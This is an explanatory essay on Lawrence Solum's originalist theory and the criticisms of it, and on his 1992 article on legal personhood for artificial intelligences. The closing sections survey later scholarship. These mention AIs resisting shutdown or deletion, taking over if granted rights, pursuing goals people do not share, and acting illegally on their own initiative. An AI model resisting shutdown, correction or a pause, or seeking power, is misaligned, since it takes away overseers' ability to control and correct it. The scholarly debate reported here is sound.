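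Whether originalism restrains judges in practice is partly an empirical question. Chapman University's *Georgetown Law Professor Presents Case for Originalism at Latest Chapman Dialogue* (2015) reports that Solum and the law professor Lawrence Rosenthal agreed at a lecture that research could help show how closely originalist and other judges follow original meaning. In his testimony, Solum accepted that no constitutional theory can work if ideology corrupts the justices, and he told the senators to look for "the virtue of judicial integrity".

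### Does originalism favor conservatives?

Solum told the committee that he was neither a conservative nor a libertarian. He asked Democrats whether, with a Republican president choosing the next justice, they would prefer a conservative who felt bound by the text or one who did not. He also rejected the claim that originalists would have to overrule *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation. He sees very good historical evidence that segregation violated the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment's Privileges or Immunities Clause. Scholars have long disputed this history.

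In *Surprising Originalism*, Solum (2018) calls the political results of original meaning "a mixed bag". One of his examples is *Bradwell v. Illinois* (1873), in which the Supreme Court let Illinois bar women from practicing law. Solum thinks the Privileges or Immunities Clause should have protected Myra Bradwell. He treats the justices' belief that women lacked the intellect for legal work as a factual error, which does not bind later judges. He also suggests that judges may violate the Seventh Amendment right to a jury in civil cases by dismissing many lawsuits before they reach a jury, as they now do. These examples show that originalism can produce results progressives like, but not how often it does.

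Law professor Eric Segall (2018) objects in *Just the Facts Originalism* that a theory this flexible amounts to living constitutionalism, the view that constitutional law can and should change with circumstances and values. He points out that people in 1873 thought the Fourteenth Amendment allowed states to keep women out of the legal profession. If judges may set that view aside as a factual error, he argues, they may do the same with old views about gay people, abortion or guns. Most litigation concerns vague clauses, so he thinks fixing their meaning makes no practical difference if judges can update how they apply. He adds that the Seventh Amendment's ratifiers may have wrongly assumed that courts would always have time for so many jury trials, which would give judges an excuse to update that clause too.

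The jury example is Segall's weakest. A belief about how busy courts would be may help explain why people adopted the amendment, but Solum separates a text's purpose from its communicative content, and the amendment does not make the right depend on the courts' workload. Segall's argument is stronger for vague clauses. Solum himself had written in 2010 that some forms of originalism and living constitutionalism are compatible, provided that living constitutionalists stay within the construction zone.

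The remaining disagreement is over whether judges may ignore clear text, though it rarely affects the outcome of a case. Segall says that almost no legal scholar thinks they may. But in his testimony Solum cited David Strauss, a leading living constitutionalist at the University of Chicago, who has written that original understandings eventually "lose their force". Solum reads Strauss as saying that the Court could in time overrule even an amendment passed to reverse one of its own decisions, such as the Sixteenth Amendment on income tax.

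### Intentions and legal methods

Some of Solum's sharpest critics are other originalists. Larry Alexander, his former colleague at San Diego, holds that a text means what its authors intended to convey. On this view, letters mean nothing until somebody uses them to say something, so an interpreter who ignores the author has nothing to interpret.

Solum accepts part of this. He grants that the words of the Constitution could mean something else in a novel about a different world, so he too ties meaning to a particular act of communication. But the Philadelphia Convention met in secret and its records were not public during ratification, so the people who ratified the Constitution had to rely on the text and on facts they could all know. Solum therefore excludes from the public meaning anything a delegate privately meant that no reader could have gathered. An intentionalist can answer that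 "the public" did not share a single mind either. Solum looks to patterns of usage instead of minds, which works well for "domestic violence" but less well for words that people then used in conflicting ways.

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport think Solum leaves too much unsettled. They hold that the rules lawyers used to read legal texts when the Constitution was adopted helped determine its meaning. Their *What Is Original Public Meaning?* (2024) argues that the historical record is inconsistent with Solum's position. In a paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *McGinnis & Rappaport on the Constitution’s Own Interpretive Method* (2026), they go further and argue that the old legal rules substantially narrow the construction zone. They also find historical support for a "51–49 rule", under which an interpreter chooses the better-supported reading even when the evidence is almost even.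 Solum marked the paper "Highly Recommended!"

Solum had answered an earlier version of the argument in 2010 by sorting the lawyers' rules into two groups. Some are rules of thumb about language that help a reader find the meaning already in a text, such as the presumption that no part of it is superfluous. Others govern what courts do with a meaning once they have found it. Under one of these, judges read a statute to avoid a constitutional problem even where its ordinary meaning would create one. Such a rule makes sense only if linguistic meaning and legal effect differ. Solum admitted that legal conventions can shape the meaning of texts written for specialists, such as the technical parts of the tax code. Much therefore depends on whether the Constitution was addressed mainly to lawyers or to the public.

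Solum also doubts that better evidence can resolve vagueness. If a host asks you not to bring any tall men to her party, her words set no exact height cutoff. The 51–49 rule would help when a phrase has two possible meanings and the evidence slightly favors one, but not when the speaker never set a cutoff. McGinnis and Rappaport may still be right that eighteenth-century judges had legal rules for such cases. In Solum's terms those would be rules of construction, and it would still be an open question whether they bind judges today.

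### The dead hand

Living constitutionalists often object that originalism lets the dead rule the living. This is an objection to the constraint principle, and Solum points out that it assumes fixation, since an old text could not constrain anyone if its meaning changed over time.

Solum responded at the Gorsuch hearing that most of the Constitution sets up a structure of government and protects broad liberties, and that judges can apply both to new circumstances. Where the text has become a real obstacle, Americans can amend it, as they have done 27 times. Solum thinks living constitutionalism weakens the amendment process, because a movement that can win five votes on the Supreme Court has little reason to seek the broad consensus that an amendment needs.

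The Constitution's 27 amendments make the amendment process look easier than it is. Ten were adopted together as the Bill of Rights, and the most recent to take effect was proposed in 1789. Solum admits that the process is hard, and thinks it should require consensus. But this doesn't help people who live under a rule that most Americans reject but too few states will agree to change.

### Who raises the original meaning?

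A more practical problem arises when neither side in a case mentions original meaning. American courts generally decide cases on the issues and arguments that the parties present, which the Supreme Court has called the party presentation principle since 2008. Lawyers choose arguments to win and often have good reason to rely on precedent rather than original meaning. A judge who follows the principle strictly may then have to decide a constitutional question without considering the meaning that should constrain her under Solum's theory.

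In *Making the Party Presentation Principle Safe for Originalism* (2026), Randy Barnett and Solum propose limiting the party presentation principle. Richard Primus, a constitutional scholar at the University of Michigan, suggests in a reply that the same dynamics might instead be a reason to limit judicial originalism. Legal Theory Blog announced the reply in *Primus on Originalist Reform in a Common-Law System* (2026).

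Solum's own principle that parties should have a chance to be heard partly supports Primus's caution, since a party who loses on a historical argument that nobody raised has had no chance to answer it. The court could avoid this by asking both sides for further briefs on the original meaning before it decides, but that would take more time and money from parties who may have no interest in the history.

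## The 1992 article on legal personhood for artificial intelligences

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) asked whether a computer program could ever be a party in an American court, where nearly all parties are human beings or organizations run by them. He called the question "only theoretical" because no program at the time had abilities that would lead a court to take it seriously. The article predates most of his work on originalism and virtue.

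Solum was mainly interested in a philosophical dispute about whether a machine could think. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing had proposed replacing that question with a game, now known as the Turing Test. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if it fools questioners about half the time. The American philosopher John Searle objected with a story known as the Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with an English rule book that shows which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. People outside believe that someone in the room understands Chinese, but the person inside is only matching shapes. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

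Solum thought the debate had become too abstract because nothing practical depended on who won. A court has to decide the case in front of it, so he turned the philosophers' claims into legal arguments to see which would change the result. He also thought the law contains a good deal of practical knowledge, though he warned in a footnote against moving too quickly from a legal conclusion to a moral one.

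Solum took his definition of a legal person from the jurist John Chipman Gray. Legal persons differ in their rights and duties, but most can own property and go to court. Some have been very unlike human beings: temples had rights in Rome, admiralty courts can find a ship "guilty", and in a 1920s Indian case an appeal court appointed a lawyer for a family idol whose custody was in dispute. Gray thought it a fiction to call something a person unless it had intelligence and will. Solum built one thought experiment around intelligence and another around will.

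### Could a program manage a trust?

A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit, for example by investing a dead parent's money and paying the income to the children. Solum imagines a program taking over this job in three stages. At first the program places the investment orders, pays the beneficiaries and prepares the tax return, while a human trustee makes the investment decisions and reviews its work. Then programs become better investors than people. Those who set up trusts start requiring the trustee to follow the program's advice, and one person can look after tens of thousands of trusts, doing little more than signing documents and contacting lawyers when there is a lawsuit. Finally, someone who wants to save the trustee's fee, or who fears embezzlement, names the program as trustee instead of a human.

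One objection is that a program could not answer for its mistakes, because it has no money to compensate the beneficiaries and cannot be jailed. Solum replies that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, weakens this reply by arguing that if a central fund pays for the harm that AI systems cause, the arrangement resembles compulsory insurance and their personality is "a mere formality". Personhood would still matter in Solum's example, because a trustee has to hold legal title to the property, but the beneficiaries could be compensated without it.

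Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, so Solum turns to punishment. He sees no difficulty if the purpose of punishment is deterrence, because the program he has described cannot steal. Other theories are harder to apply, since it makes little sense to say that a trust program deserves to suffer or that switching it off would teach human trustees a lesson. Solum leaves this problem open but points out that the law punishes corporations even though it is unclear whether they can deserve it.

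Another objection is that a program can follow rules but cannot exercise judgment. Solum takes an example from a standard summary of American trust law, in which a will directs the trustee to invest in bonds of the Imperial Russian government. After the revolution the new government repudiates the bonds, and a court will order the trustee to stop buying them. Solum pictures a program that goes on buying, "chuckling to itself about the bargain prices". The terms of a trust could tell the program to hand over to a human when circumstances change, but the program would first have to notice the change. A trustee may also have to be fair to both a widow who needs more income now and the children who will inherit what is left, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. Solum adds that human trustees often handle such decisions badly too.

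Solum could find no legal category of trustee limited to simple trusts. Because anyone allowed to manage a simple trust may also manage a difficult one, an AI trustee would need to cope with new situations, make judgments of fairness and act sensibly in litigation. He thinks an AI able to pass the Turing Test would be more than competent enough, and one unable to discuss baseball or cake-baking might still qualify.

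This makes his answer on deterrence less convincing. The program that is incapable of theft is too simple to be a trustee under the rules he describes. He admits in a footnote that a more capable one might break the law on its own initiative, for instance by collecting inside information from other AIs. Deterrence would then matter, and he does not say what would deter such a program.

The law could create a new category of limited trustee, with a human in reserve. Solum thinks it would be odd to object that this person is the real trustee of thousands of trusts that the AI runs without ever calling for help. If a friend manages a family's trust, with the understanding that a lawyer will take over if trouble arises, and none ever does, nobody would say that the lawyer had been the trustee all along. Searle's Chinese Room argument does not change this either, because although Searle could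 deny that the program understands stock prices, he does not claim that it would invest badly.

### A program sues for its freedom

Solum sets the second thought experiment in the indefinite future. People talk to their grammar checkers and discuss the traffic with their cars, and AIs manage factories and write best-selling romance novels. One AI claims that the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, prohibits anyone from owning it, and a lawyer sues its owner on its behalf.

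Some constitutional rights for AIs would be easy to justify by their benefits to people. Solum draws on his 1989 article about freedom of speech to note that protecting AI speech might give human listeners useful information. He sets such reasons aside and asks whether an AI should have rights for its own sake.

The owner might first reply that only human beings can have these rights. Corporations already have some of them, but Solum doesn't think this helps the AI, because a corporation's rights may only stand in for those of its shareholders. His better answer is that our idea of a person comes from a world where every person we have met was human, and it might change if we lived among AIs with many human qualities. He has no real answer to someone who says that morality covers only human beings. The position reminds him of slave owners who denied rights to people because they were not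 white, but he concedes that this intuition does not refute it.

A variant of this objection is that AIs might become smarter than humans and, if they had rights, might take over. Solum calls this the "paranoid anthropocentric" argument and finds it hard to take seriously. If AIs were dangerous, he writes, "the solution is not to create them in the first place". This advice is reasonable for someone deciding whether to build an AI, but less useful to a court once one exists, especially if the danger became apparent only later. It also assumes that rights would not affect the danger, though they could make an AI harder to stop or give it less reason to resist.

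### Souls, consciousness and other missing qualities

Most of the owner's remaining arguments are that the AI lacks something essential to a person. Solum rejects one of these, that the AI has no soul, without deciding whether it has one. He relies on the requirement of public reason, which he connects with John Rawls and had defended in articles in 1990 and 1991. People in a modern society will always disagree about religion and what makes a life good, so the state should justify its decisions with reasons they could all accept as reasonable. Solum gives the example of a court that overturned *Roe v. Wade* on the ground that fetuses receive souls at conception. That court would violate the requirement, as would one that dismissed the AI's case on the ground that machines have no souls.

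Solum accepts that consciousness matters, so he cannot dismiss it in the same way. If an AI cannot experience its own life as good or bad, he sees no reason to protect it for its own sake. In his imagined trial, the AI testifies that it is conscious. The owner's lawyer calls it a zombie, the philosophers' term for something that acts as if it were aware but is not. The AI's lawyer replies that nobody can directly observe another person's consciousness either, and that we judge other people by what they say and do. Solum thinks a jury could decide either way. As far as we know, only brains have ever produced consciousness, so he would start with a presumption against the AI, though the jurors' everyday dealings with AIs might overcome it.

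Today this looks like the weakest part of the article. The essay *Tool or Colleague?*, which opposes AI personhood, argues that the way we talk about chatbots encourages us to see persons where there are none, and that we mistake unpredictable output for a will. Such programs learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they can produce the words of a conscious being whether or not they are conscious. An AI's testimony about itself is therefore weaker evidence of consciousness than a neighbor's. Solum partly anticipated the problem. He accepted that behavior can mislead, and that a good scientific theory of consciousness could show that a convincing AI was only simulating consciousness.

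Solum treats several other qualities in much the same way. Searle's Chinese Room argument was about intentionality, the way thoughts are about things. Solum suspects that judges would have little patience with it if everyone already said that the car "knows" the good shortcuts. On emotion, he cites Mr. Spock, whom Dr. McCoy treats as a person although he appears to have no human feelings. An AI might also lack free will, but human actions have causes too, and Solum thinks an action is free if it results from conscious reasoning. He imagines a remote control with an "Obey" button that could override an AI's will. An AI under such control would have lost something important, but the mere possibility of the device would not count against other AIs, just as inventing one for human brains would not count against other humans.

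The owner could also say that the AI has no interests because it cannot lead a good life. Solum replies that people disagree too deeply about the good life for a court to use any one account of it. This is hard to reconcile with his treatment of consciousness, since some people also reject the philosophical claim that only beings with experiences and ends of their own deserve such rights. In a footnote he mentions the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt, who thought that people may rely on religious reasons when public reasons cannot settle who counts as a person.

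### Property and the conclusion

The owner's last argument is that people made the AI and are entitled to what they make. Solum traces this to John Locke's view that people own the products of their labor. Taken literally, the argument would also let parents own their children. Locke avoided this result by saying that God, not the parents, gives children life, but Solum thinks we would reject slavery for children even if parents made them in the fullest sense. Saying that AIs are artificial doesn't help either, because nobody would think scientists owned an exact copy of a human being that they had built from raw chemicals. He concludes that the property argument adds nothing, because we first have to decide whether the AI is a person.

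The article never decides in favor of legal personhood for AIs, but it concludes that "we would have very good reason to treat AIs as persons" if they behaved in the right way and cognitive science confirmed that the processes behind their behavior were relatively similar to those of the human mind. Solum does not say that both conditions are necessary, so an AI that worked quite differently from a brain remains a hard case. He thinks nobody can settle the general question until life with AIs makes it urgent, and that this experience may also change how people think about the answer.

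Solum then turns to fetuses, people in permanent vegetative states and intelligent animals, about which courts already have to decide cases without an agreed theory of personhood. He wants judges to avoid grand theories, look for principled compromise and, if they find no common ground, respect the rights of people who recognize one another as fellow citizens. The just judge of his later work similarly relies on shared norms. But this advice favors those whose status nobody disputes. An AI seeking its freedom is not yet recognized as a fellow citizen, and the court has to decide whether it should be.

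The article asks what the law should do and does not make an originalist argument. Solum deals with original intentions in a footnote that cites his 1989 article on originalism. He writes that the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment probably had no intentions about AI, so one would have to look at the general principles behind their idea of a person. Under the originalist theory he developed later, a court would start with what the words of the amendments conveyed to the public in the 1860s. If those words covered only human beings, the constraint principle would normally prevent a court from reading AIs into them, whatever cognitive science discovered. Congress or a state could still give AIs rights by statute.

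### Was Solum the first?

In 2020 Solum told the University of Virginia School of Law that "No one had considered the possibility" before him and that his article had given rise to an entire literature. The article contradicts the first claim. In note 10, Solum credits Christopher Stone, the law professor who asked in 1972 whether trees should have standing to sue, with raising the same questions about computers in a footnote. Solum adds that Stone returned to the subject in a 1987 book, where he asked whether a robot should have standing and discussed the criminal liability of AIs. Solum also cites work on a related question, including a 1982 piece by Timothy Butler on whether a computer can be an author. It would be safer to say that Solum gave AI personhood an unusually long and careful early treatment.

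Virginia's announcement instead describes the article as the first to predict the wide use of AI for work traditionally done by lawyers. That is a poor description of an article about whether an AI could serve as a trustee or sue for its freedom. The article may also not have been the first to make such a prediction, since its notes cite two 1987 books on expert systems in law.

The same announcement credits Solum with another successful prediction. He noted that AI now commonly creates work product and that the European Union has a legal framework that recognizes this. If he meant legal personhood, the claim is wrong. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that could pay for the damage they cause. The resolution, which Chesterman describes as a call to consider the idea, did not make it law. Hundreds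 of experts signed an open letter against the idea, and *Tool or Colleague?* reports that later EU proposals dropped it. If Solum meant rules about work that AI produces, the 1992 article does not predict those either. It only has a footnote mentioning a dispute over who would own the copyright in an AI's novel.

Solum also told Virginia that the law might one day grant personhood to AIs with "sufficient capacity to perform the functions of other legal persons". This is a fair summary of the article's trustee example, but in the article that capacity is not enough for constitutional rights.

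### Later debate

Later writers have continued to discuss the article. Chesterman calls it "seminal", and *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, an essay on the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* site, reconsiders both thought experiments in light of newer technology. Chesterman observes that people usually defend AI personhood as a useful legal device while implicitly assuming that humanlike machines would deserve it. Solum separated these two reasons by giving each its own thought experiment. Chesterman thinks states could make AI systems legal persons, but that the usual arguments do not show they should. One of his worries is that companies and individuals would shift risks onto electronic persons to escape liability.

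*Tool or Colleague?* is more critical, though it misreads one passage. It says that Solum ultimately rejects his comparison with slave owners, but he keeps the intuition and admits only that it does not answer his opponent. The paper mainly objects that Stone wanted rights for trees to serve human values, while Solum and later writers infer what we owe AIs from how we interact with them. This is a fair criticism of Solum's reliance on jurors' everyday experience. It applies less well to his trustee example, where the program gets legal status because people would find that useful.

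By 2026 the question had become a practical one. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) report in *The Rights Monster* that at least four American states explicitly prohibit AI personhood, and Liebman (2026) has written a law review article on these "nonpersonhood statutes". Delaware, meanwhile, is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run by itself. In a companion essay, *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) expects some of the demand for personhood to come from AIs themselves, as it does in Solum's second case.

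Hoel and Aguirre agree with Solum that humanlike rights require consciousness, and they look for evidence of it in how the systems work, the kind of evidence he thought could be decisive. They argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They think even a conscious AI might not qualify for such rights, because today's systems operate more like swarms than like single individuals who last over time. They also fear that almost any rights for AI would gradually lead to humans losing power, a danger Solum thought remote. They also recommend building networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, which is close to his advice not to create the problem.

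In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon (2026) call a ban on such systems plan A and offer a plan B in case people create them anyway. They argue that American law could recognize an AI as a person and still require an off-switch, because courts regularly balance one right against another and allow restrictions that follow a fair procedure. The switch would suspend the AI and save its state so that someone could restart it. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They add that an AI with rights might cooperate with being switched off, while one that people could delete at will would have more reason to resist.

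In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also connect rights with human safety. They expect advanced AIs to pursue goals that people do not share, which could lead to violent conflict. They see economic rights as a way to give both sides something to gain from bargaining. Solum continues to share new work of this kind on Legal Theory Blog. His post *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026) announced a paper by Wulf Kaal on whether an AI with a reputation to lose would accept a temporary pause.
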